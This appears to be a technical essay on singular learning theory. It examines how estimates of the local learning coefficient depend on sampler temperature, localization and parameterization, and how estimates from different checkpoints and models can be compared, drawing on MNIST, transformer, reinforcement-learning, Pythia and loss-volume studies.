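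This explains an apparent disagreement about what the estimate means. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to sort lists of numbers. The estimate rose during the first hundred steps, levelled off, and then fell as the two attention heads divided the range of numbers between them. Urdshals and Urdshals interpret a larger estimate as a narrower basin, and therefore a more complex model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against thinking about basin width, because curvature doesn't affect the coefficient. This is true in the limit, but at a finite t a narrower basin does raise the estimate. The late fall in the sorting network's estimate could therefore reflect a wider basin, a lower limiting value or both. Urdshals and Urdshals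 also found that the ranks of the matrices describing the two heads began to drop at the same stage, which is evidence of simplification that doesn't depend on the sampler's temperature.

A single run can show how sensitive an estimate is to steepness. The mean-based estimate minus the variance-based one is the slope of λ(t) against log t. If the two estimates are 100 and 70, a 10% steepening would raise the mean-based estimate by about 2.9. For larger changes, an experimenter can measure both checkpoints at several values of t. If only the steepness changed, plotting the estimates against log t should give two copies of the same curve, shifted sideways by log c. A change in the height of a plateau would rule out this explanation. A good match wouldn't prove that the limits are equal, since the curves could still separate at finer scales.

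### Equal temperature and equal tolerance

The samples' mean excess loss is λ(t)/t, so if the estimate of λ(t) doubles from one checkpoint to a later one at the same t, the mean excess loss also doubles.

The alternative is to choose a tolerance ε and adjust t at each checkpoint until the samples' mean loss is ε above the minimum. The estimate is then tε. Only one t can give this mean, because the mean excess loss falls steadily as t rises.

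Comparing checkpoints at equal tolerance instead of equal temperature can change the size of a difference considerably. Suppose an earlier and a later checkpoint have estimates of 50 and 100 at t = 1,000, and both estimates grow like √t. Their tolerances are 0.05 and 0.1. Lowering the later checkpoint's tolerance to 0.05 requires raising its t to 4,000, which raises its estimate to 200. The later estimate is therefore twice the earlier one at equal temperature but four times as large at equal tolerance.

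The order of the two checkpoints is more robust. If checkpoint A has a higher coefficient than checkpoint B at the same t, its samples have a higher mean excess loss. To bring both checkpoints to a tolerance ε between the two means, we have to raise t for A and lower it for B. The matched coefficient is tε, so A's is still higher. The order can reverse only at tolerances outside that range. So with an accurate sampler and correct reference losses, a comparison at fixed t gives the right order for tolerances between the two means, but not the right ratio.

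Matching tolerances doesn't remove the effect of steepness. In the example with three curvatures, the original landscape has a mean excess loss of 0.00075 at t = 1,000. After the tenfold steepening, getting the same mean requires t of about 1,294, where the estimate is 0.97. This is slightly further from the original 0.75 than the estimate at equal temperature. Matching makes "nearly optimal" mean the same thing at every checkpoint, but it requires several runs per checkpoint and a reference loss accurate to well within ε.

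### Checkpoints on a slope

During training, a checkpoint usually isn't at a minimum, so the samples can have a lower loss than the checkpoint. In Cai's linear example, a gradient g moves the centre of the sampled Gaussian downhill by th²g without changing its radius h. The samples' average loss is then th²‖g‖² below the checkpoint's, and the variance of their loss is h²‖g‖², so the mean-based and variance-based estimates are −t²h²‖g‖² and +t²h²‖g‖². A negative estimate can therefore occur with a working sampler because the checkpoint is on a slope. As training levels off and g shrinks, the mean-based estimate rises and the variance-based one falls, both toward zero, although the landscape has no curvature anywhere.

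Curvature changes the two estimates differently. Suppose one direction has a gradient of 0.1, with t = 1,000 and γ = 100, so that h = 0.1. With no curvature, the mean-based estimate is −100 and the variance-based estimate is +100. With a curvature of 1, Cai's formulas give −4.5 and 0.49. The minimum is now close enough for the samples to gather around it, so the variance-based estimate is near the limiting value of 1/2. The mean-based estimate is still negative because it is measured relative to the checkpoint's loss, which is 0.005 above the minimum.

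When the Gaussian is much tighter than the loss in every direction, the mean-based estimate is approximately

(t/γ) × (½ × sum of the curvatures − t‖g‖²)

Strengthening the localization shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it brings a negative estimate closer to zero, but only a lower t can make the estimate positive. Stable estimates obtained with such tight localization are not very informative, because a positive estimate then mainly measures total curvature, which does not affect the limiting coefficient of a nondegenerate minimum.

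### Five networks trained on MNIST

Cai tested both kinds of estimate on five small ReLU networks that learned to classify MNIST digits. The networks started from different random weights and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Cai ran the sampler five times at every checkpoint, with t = 10,000. The radius of the Gaussian was a fixed multiple of the network's root-mean-square weight at that checkpoint.

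Early in training, the sampler mostly moved the networks to lower loss. After one epoch, the networks' average loss was 0.79, and the mean-based estimate was −3,161 because the samples' loss averaged 0.32 below the checkpoint's. The estimate became positive after the eighth epoch and reached 373 by the hundredth. This trend depends on the reference loss. When Cai instead used the lowest loss along each sampled path as the reference, the estimate fell during training from 235 to 91.

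After correction for noise in the loss evaluations, the variance-based estimate at a radius of one root-mean-square weight fell by 86–88% in all five networks, reached its minimum between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28–39%. Without the correction, the variance kept falling between epochs 40 and 100 in every network, because evaluation noise made up 77.5% of it at epoch 40 and then declined.

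Cai repeated the measurement at three other radii. The table gives averages over the five networks, with late changes measured from epoch 40 to epoch 100.

| Relative radius | Corrected, epoch 1 | Corrected, epoch 40 | Corrected, epoch 100 | Late change, raw | Late change, corrected | Networks with a corrected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 | −346 | +5.5 | 5 of 5 |
| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | −242 | +48 | 5 of 5 |
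| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 | −8 | +101 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 | +76 | +53 | 4 of 5 |

The raw late change goes from clearly negative to positive as the radius grows. At the largest radius, however, its standard deviation across networks is 72, nearly as large as the change. The corrected change is positive in 19 of 20 cases. This is good evidence that the fall and rebound are reproducible in these networks at these scales, and that evaluation noise can hide them.

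At epoch 40 the corrected estimate is 13 times as large at the widest radius as at the narrowest. These measurements are far from a plateau, so the estimate's fall and rise isn't evidence that the limiting coefficient fell and rose. We would also expect a shrinking gradient to produce the early fall. A change in gradient alone can't explain the late rise, because it would move the corrected and mean-based estimates in opposite directions, and the mean-based estimate, measured from the checkpoint, rises too.

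Growing weights could explain the rebound between epochs 40 and 100, since larger weights widen the Gaussian. At epoch 40, doubling the relative radius from 1 to 2 multiplies the corrected estimate by 2.6. At that rate, a 19% increase in the root-mean-square weight would produce the whole rebound. Repeating the measurement with the same absolute radius at every checkpoint would test this.

Cai also subtracted the linear part of the loss along each sampled path. The late change was then positive in only 3 of the 20 cases. Cai therefore describes the rebound as a property of the probe at a given radius rather than of a stationary learning coefficient. The subtraction doesn't isolate curvature either, because the linear part and the remainder were strongly correlated.

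### Turning points in transformer training

Hoogland and colleagues use the estimate to divide training into stages. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a smaller transformer, with about 50,000, that had to infer a linear function from examples in its input. They placed the stage boundaries where the estimate stopped changing over training time. (They call these points plateaus, but they are unrelated to plateaus in t.)

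In the language model, the first stage ends at 900 steps, about when the model had learned which tokens commonly follow which. In the second stage, it learned longer common phrases. In the third and fourth, from 6,500 to 17,000 steps, it formed the induction circuit that continues repeated sequences. The estimated learning coefficient fell during the third stage and rose during the other three.

The sampler's settings stayed fixed across checkpoints. For the language model, nβ was 100/log 100, or 21.7, which uses the batch size of 100 as n instead of the size of the dataset. The text gives the localization strength γ as 100, but the table of settings lists 200. For the regression model, the settings work out to nβ and γ of about 67 each. Every checkpoint also used the same random noise and batches. Neighbouring estimates therefore share much of their random error, which smooths the curve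 but doesn't remove a bias that changes during training.

Their checks cover several possible problems:

- They trained each model five times. The first four stages appeared in every language model, and all five stages in every regression model.

- Changing the sampler's batch size made almost no difference to the regression model's estimates, and neither did enlarging the dataset beyond a certain size.

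- Replacing the training loss with a proper likelihood kept the checkpoints in the same order, although it lowered the final estimate.

- They varied step size, temperature and localization together on the final regression checkpoint, then tried the chosen settings on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the sampler diverge earlier.

The sweep over temperature and localization was a way to choose settings, and it doesn't show whether the stage boundaries would stay in place at another scale. In principle they could move. Suppose a network has N equally curved directions, N shrinks at a rate of 10% per thousand steps, and their curvature a grows at a rate of 50% per thousand steps. The estimate, (N/2) × ta/(ta + γ), rises while the curvature is small and falls once ta exceeds 4γ. If t is ten times as large, the estimate peaks about 4,600 steps earlier.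 The limiting coefficient, N/2, falls throughout.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as a boundary. But their main finding relies only on where the curve turns. If boundaries in the estimate repeatedly coincide with changes in what the model can do, the estimate is useful for detecting those changes, whatever its relation to the limit. Recomputing the curve at a second temperature would show how much the detected boundaries depend on that setting.

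The suggestion that a falling estimate means a simpler model needs more evidence, since a flatter loss could also cause the fall. There is some evidence for the regression model. After about 20,000 steps, the estimate kept rising while the sum of the loss's curvatures and the largest curvature fell. After about 120,000 steps, the estimate was falling while both curvature measures rose. A uniform change in steepness would normally move all three in the same direction. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the steepest directions dominate both curvature measures, while the estimate responds most to directions with curvatures near γ/t, which is about 1 here.

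The weights provide more direct support. While the regression model's estimate was falling, many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains the fall.

Another approach avoids mid-training checkpoints. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied transformers that first learned a general regression method and later switched to memorizing a fixed set of tasks. They estimated coefficients only for fully trained networks, using networks that ended training with the general method to represent the earlier phase. For the memorizing networks, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and exceeded the general method's estimate at about the number of tasks where the switch began to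 appear. This approach avoids the problem of slopes, but it assumes that the solution at the end of one run resembles the solution that another run passed through.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* applies the same method to agents that move a mouse toward cheese on a grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner. The loss is the regret, which is the best possible expected return minus the agent's own. The agents typically learned in three stages. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell and the estimate rose, both sharply.

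Every estimate used nβ = 1,000 and a localization strength of 200. The researchers chose these settings to keep the sampler from improving the agent, drifting to a generic policy, or staying so close to the checkpoint that noise obscured the excess regret. Across 25 training runs, the estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages.

Dividing by nβ gives average excess regrets of 0.028, 0.126 and 0.329, so the tolerance grew almost twelvefold during training. The return can't exceed 1, so the agents sampled in the last stage had lost about a third or more of the best possible return. If the sampler was accurate and the checkpoints were at minima, the order of the three stages would be the same at a shared tolerance of 0.126, but the ratios between them could be quite different.

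A nonzero gradient could also have lowered the early estimates. In flat directions at these settings, a gradient of length 0.1 subtracts 50 from the estimate, half the difference between the first two stages. Gradients this large seem unlikely because the regret was nearly constant within each stage, but measuring them would settle the question.

The paper's checks address other concerns. A test rejected a linear relation between the estimate and the regret (p ≈ 0.0001), so the estimate isn't just a rescaled version of the regret. The weights grew steadily in size, with no jumps at the transitions. Moderate changes to the threshold for detecting a stage barely affected the timing of the last transition but had more effect on the one before it.

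They also recomputed the estimates with the cheese always in the corner, where agents in the second and third stages both have zero regret. The transition between these stages still often appeared as a spike or a change of slope in the estimates. This comparison largely avoids the problem of checkpoints that aren't minima, but the estimates were much noisier. None of these checks varies nβ or the localization strength.

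In every run, the estimate also declined gradually during the third stage, although the agent's behaviour barely changed. The researchers attribute the decline to simpler representations of the same policy emerging during training. It could also be explained by growing margins between the scores of good and bad moves, since larger margins make the regret flatter around the checkpoint without changing the policy much.

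The timing of the changes is enough to conclude that sharp drops in regret come with sharp rises in the estimate. Predicting when a Bayesian learner would switch between stages also requires the sizes of the differences between them. According to the paper's theory, the critical number of trajectories n satisfies n/log n = (difference in limiting coefficients)/(difference in regret). Using the measured difference of 98 between the first two stages as the numerator would require evidence that both estimates are close to their limits.

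## Comparing different models

Two models can swap places when we measure them at a different scale, even if every estimate is exact. Suppose that the loss of model A has four directions of curvature 1 and the loss of model B has ten directions of curvature 10⁻⁴. Both have a Gaussian prior with γ = 1, centred on the minimum. The formula for quadratic landscapes gives their coefficients, and ½ Σ log(1 + ta_i/γ) gives their free energies:

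| t | λ(t), model A | λ(t), model B | F(t), model A | F(t), model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2.00 | 0.45 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| 10⁴ | 2.00 | 2.50 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| 10⁵ | 2.00 | 4.55 | 23.0 | 12.0 |
| 10⁶ | 2.00 | 4.95 | 27.6 | 23.1 |

The coefficients cross near t = 6,700, where both models have a mean excess loss of about 0.0003. Model A has the larger coefficient at looser tolerances and model B at stricter ones. A comparison at t = 1,000 orders the models correctly for excess losses around 0.001 but gives the wrong order for the limits, which are 2 for model A and 5 for model B.

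The crossing point also depends on the localization strength γ, because these coefficients depend only on t/γ. At t = 10⁵, B has the larger coefficient if γ = 1, but if γ = 100, B's coefficient drops to 0.45 while A's stays at 2.00.

### Slope and volume

The free energy is the area under λ(t) plotted against log t. Model A's curve rises early and B's rises late, so B's area stays smaller long after its coefficient has overtaken A's. At t = 10⁶, B has the larger coefficient, but its low-loss volume is still larger than A's by a factor of e^4.6, or about 95. The free energies cross near t = 4.6 million, almost 700 times the value at which the coefficients cross. Which model counts as simpler therefore depends on why they are being compared.

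Bayesian preference between models depends on their free energies. If A and B fit the data equally well and start with equal odds, then after a million examples the posterior odds favour B by about 95 to 1. B would lose this advantage if its loss were 4.6 millionths higher per example. These figures treat γ = 1 as the models' real prior. If a Gaussian is used only to keep a sampler near its checkpoint, the resulting free energy is relative to that Gaussian, and it may rank two architectures differently than a free energy computed with their real priors.

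Description length also depends on volume. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* shows this with a two-part code, in which a sender transmits a model, then the data encoded with that model. The sender and receiver share a finite grid of models, fine enough that every distribution the network can express is within ε of a grid point. Grid points with more parameter volume get shorter codes, of length log(total volume/V(ε)). A coarse grid adds extra bits to the encoding of every example, while a grid much finer than 1/n uses extra bits to specify distinctions between models that n examples can't support. The best tolerance is therefore about 1/n, and the length of the model's code depends on the volume at that tolerance.

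At t = 10⁶, the free energies of A and B are about 40 and 33 bits. Their coefficients measure only how quickly these free energies grow as the tolerance shrinks further. Halving the tolerance again would add about 2 bits for A and 5 for B.

The expected loss on the next example depends on the slope. If we ignore sampling noise, this loss exceeds the minimum by λ(n)/n, which after a million examples is 0.000002 for A and 0.000005 for B. B therefore makes slightly worse predictions than A from this point on, but a Bayesian still prefers it because the free energy adds up the losses on all the examples so far. B predicted better for roughly the first 6,700 examples, and A's lower losses since then have not yet offset that advantage.

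Vaintrob writes in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that models that generalize well tend to have larger low-loss basins, and that a version of this is a theorem. The sum over examples gives one sense in which the claim is true. When two models have the same minimum loss, the one with more low-loss volume has the lower average loss over the whole course of Bayesian learning. This result doesn't determine which model predicts better at the end.

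### Differences in units and settings

A and B have the same loss units, prior and t. Real networks often differ in all three, and in how their parameters are scaled.

Suppose someone rewrites model B with each parameter in units a hundred times as large, so that w = 100u. The model can express the same functions, but its curvature with respect to u is 10⁻⁴ × 100², or 1. With γ = 1 on the new parameters, B's coefficient at t = 1,000 is 5.0 instead of 0.45, and B has a larger coefficient than A at every t. The limit is 5 in both versions because smooth reparameterization doesn't change it. To recover the old curve at finite t, the experimenter would also have to rescale the Gaussian by setting γ to 10,000.

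Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on one such change. They multiplied one layer of a small ReLU network by a constant and divided the next layer by it, which doesn't change the network's function. The estimate stayed the same, within statistical error, for constants spanning eight orders of magnitude. However, they had to rescale the sampler's steps by factors they set by hand from the known constant. When we compare two unrelated networks, we don't know the corresponding factors. Better steps also only help the sampler reach its target distribution. If that distribution includes a fixed Gaussian, the correct answer at finite t can still depend on the parameterization.

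The units of the loss can differ between language models with different tokenizers. If one tokenizer splits a text into 20% fewer tokens, the same change in the probability of the whole text changes the average loss per token by 25% more. Running both models at the same nβ therefore measures them at resolutions that differ by 25%.

Dataset size affects the coefficient if the experimenter follows Watanabe's rule, because nβ then grows with n. Model B's coefficient would be 0.49 with 10,000 examples and 4.39 with a million, although the model and its population loss are the same.

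The same γ can also constrain different networks to different degrees. At γ = 300, the Gaussian alone lets each weight move by about 0.06, which is small relative to a weight of 1 but about three times the size of a weight of 0.02, and wider networks usually have smaller weights. The total distance the weights can move together grows with the square root of the number of parameters, from about 220 for a model with 14 million parameters to 4,800 for one with 6.9 billion.

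For the MNIST networks, Cai scaled the radius to the root-mean-square weight, which corrects for the size of the weights but not for their number. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends a weak prior that matches the weight decay used in training. This at least ties the prior to the training procedure, but two networks trained with different weight decay would then have different priors.

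Even exact limits wouldn't rank the functions that two architectures compute by their complexity. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is 1/2 when f₁ is the true function but only 1/16 when f₂ is. The lookup table has the lower coefficient because w⁸ is tiny over much of w's range, so many values of w give nearly the same output as the table. The coefficient measures how precisely the parameters of this particular model must be set. The example is artificial, and Lau and colleagues think the coefficient might depend less on architecture among neural networks.

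### Comparisons with a shared context

Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between models that have a "shared context". They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images and changed one training setting at a time. They kept the sampler's settings the same within each set of runs and repeated each run with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to higher test accuracy and a lower estimate. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't be used to distinguish the networks.

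This design removes most of the differences described above, since the architecture, data, nβ and γ are the same. The trained networks can still differ in the size of their weights and the steepness of their loss. With 50,000 training images, Watanabe's rule gives an nβ of about 4,600, and with γ = 1 the estimate is most sensitive to directions with curvatures near 0.0002. The results are good evidence about the order of the coefficients at that scale, but they don't show that the limiting coefficients have the same order.

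### Compressibility of the Pythia models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares estimates with a quantity that doesn't require a sampler. The researchers used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order, and took checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They compressed each checkpoint by quantization:

1. Clamp every weight to a range from −m to m, then round it to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values.

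2. Choose m to make the loss of the rounded model as low as possible.

3. Find the smallest number of intervals, n_q, for which rounding raises the loss by no more than 0.5.

A model that needs more intervals is less compressible. For every model size, the critical n_q rose almost linearly with the LLC estimate over a long range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98. The researchers chose a tolerance of 0.5 because the loss started to climb steeply around that point, and they found similar curves at other tolerances.

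Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. Setting m to the largest weight instead of optimizing it made the relation less linear. With low-rank approximations of the weight matrices, compressibility mostly fell as the estimate rose, but in the largest model it levelled off late in training. Models with higher estimates also tended to tolerate less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. Noise of the same absolute size everywhere gave no clear pattern, probably because the weights changed in size during training. A fixed localizing Gaussian also doesn't adjust to these changes in weight size.

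The fit is close partly because the checkpoints all come from one run. Both the estimate and the critical n_q mostly rise during training, and the researchers note that plotting n_q against the training step gives similar curves. Any quantity that rose smoothly during training could correlate well with compressibility. The linear fits also leave out some checkpoints. A stronger test would compare models at the same training step whose estimates differ for some other reason.

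The theory behind the experiment also doesn't predict what the researchers measured. Their approximate argument gives the number of bits needed per weight as

b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights. But b is the logarithm of n_q, so n_q itself should grow exponentially with λ instead of linearly. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. The predicted size is a more serious problem. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so an estimate of 500 for the model with 14 million parameters would imply 0.00004 bits per weight, whereas storing even two possible values takes 1 bit. The formula leaves out the constant in front of the volume law, which can't be ignored at such a loose tolerance.

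The estimate and the compression test also use different tolerances. For an estimate of 100, the sampled losses rise by 3.3, more than six times the increase allowed in quantization. The experiment therefore supports the claim that estimates track compressibility as a Pythia model trains, but not that they equal λ.

The researchers compare only checkpoints of one model because they assume that temperature, whose effect is poorly understood, doesn't distort those comparisons. They make no similar assumption to justify comparing models of different sizes. They also call the absolute values of the estimates unrealistic, because the estimates are in the hundreds for models whose parameter counts differ by a factor of almost 500.

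The sampler may be part of the reason. The smallest model's chains had 200 steps with a step size of 10⁻³, and the largest model's had 100 steps with a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶. In a flat direction, plain SGLD with γ = 300 needs about 3 steps to cover the Gaussian's range at the smallest model's step size and about 1,100 at the largest model's. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the study used an adaptive sampler with different effective step sizes. But a ranking of Pythia models by their estimates could easily reflect how far each chain travelled.

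### Volume at a fixed cutoff

One can also estimate a volume directly, without a temperature. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, asked how likely a network with random initial weights is to behave like a given trained one. They counted a network as similar if its predictions had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than 0.01 nats from the trained network's. For Pythia-31M, their estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

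This corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter, which is more than a plain copy of the weights would take at 32 bits each. Either the true probability is much higher than the estimate, or the trained weights are far in the tails of the initial distribution.

Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, move in a random direction and search for the distance at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. They repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into a volume. The method includes only networks that can be reached in a straight line without crossing the cutoff.

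The resulting volume estimate is almost certainly too low. In d dimensions, each direction contributes volume in proportion to the dth power of the distance from the center to the region's edge. The few directions in which the edge is far away therefore contribute nearly all the volume, and a random sample misses them. For example, a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with radius 1 along half its axes and 0.01 along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.1, but the distance to its edge is about 0.014 in almost every random direction. The estimate is then too low by about 850 orders of magnitude.

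Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by favouring directions that are probably flatter, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer already records. Their estimates are lower bounds, so the larger volumes they found with this correction are more accurate. But lower bounds on two volumes don't establish which is larger. The error is greatest for networks whose curvatures are very unequal, so a difference in shape could look like a difference in volume.

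Scherlis and Belrose tested the method on two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters. One was trained normally, and the other was "poisoned", meaning its training also rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalized worse and ended with the smaller estimated volume, with or without the correction for flat directions. Its estimated volume had been the larger of the two until about step 30,000. They think poisoning at first simply slowed learning.

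They also varied the cutoff for Pythia-31M. The slope of log volume against log cutoff was about 15.5 million, half the number of parameters, whereas LLC estimates for Pythia models are in the hundreds. They suggest the difference comes from measuring divergence instead of training loss, or from the Gaussian prior.

The method itself could also produce this slope. Almost every random direction has some component along a curved direction, so for small steps the divergence grows with the square of the distance. The measured distance is then proportional to the square root of the cutoff, and its dth power has a slope of d/2, even if most directions are exactly flat. The measured slope is therefore weak evidence about the true exponent. The logarithm of the volume is less sensitive to the cutoff, since a tenfold change in the cutoff changes the volume's exponent of 360 million by only about 4%.

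### Volume and test accuracy

A larger volume doesn't always go with better generalization. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and compared their volumes on the same small training set. They used a similar random-direction method, with a training loss cutoff of 0.1, and scaled the directions to the size of each layer's weights.

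Networks trained on only 60 MNIST digits had larger volumes, measured on those 60 digits, than networks trained on all 60,000, but their test accuracy was 67.5% compared with 97.7%. Both kinds of network fit the 60 digits, but solutions that also work on other digits occupy much less volume. The volume on a small dataset helps explain which solution training on that dataset will find, but the solution with the most volume may generalize badly.

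When the dataset was fixed and only the batch size varied, networks with larger volumes had higher test accuracy. Poisoned networks also had smaller volumes, as Scherlis and Belrose found. But in modular arithmetic, the volume shrank steadily between 500 and 5,000 epochs while test accuracy rose. As with LLC estimates, comparisons between volumes are easiest to interpret when the networks differ in only one aspect of training.

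### What a comparison should report

To make a comparison between models interpretable, researchers should report:

- **The coefficient at several values of t.** A larger t keeps the samples closer to the minimum but makes the estimates noisier, while a very small t may let the sampler move to another basin. If the curve extends to a t low enough for the coefficient to be near zero, it also gives the free energy. For models A and B, exact values at nine points, one per factor of ten from t = 0.01 to t = 10⁶, are enough to calculate both free energies at t = 10⁶ to within 0.03.

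- **The tolerance reached at each t.** This is the estimate divided by t, and it needs a stated unit, such as nats per token.

- **The localization strength γ and the typical size of the weights.** Repeating the comparison at a second γ shows whether the order depends on localization.

- **Both the mean-based and the variance-based estimates.** At t = 10⁴ these are 2.00 and 2.00 for model A but 2.50 and 1.25 for model B, so B's coefficient is still rising steeply. The variance needs Cai's correction for batch noise. Researchers should report corrected values even when they are negative, because replacing them with zero biases the average upward.

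- **The ranking, with the range of scales where it holds.** It should also specify whether it ranks coefficients or volumes.

For models A and B, such a ranking could read: "With γ = 1, A has the larger coefficient at excess losses between 0.0003 and 0.002, and B has the larger coefficient between 0.000005 and 0.0003. B has the larger low-loss volume at every t from 10³ to 10⁶."
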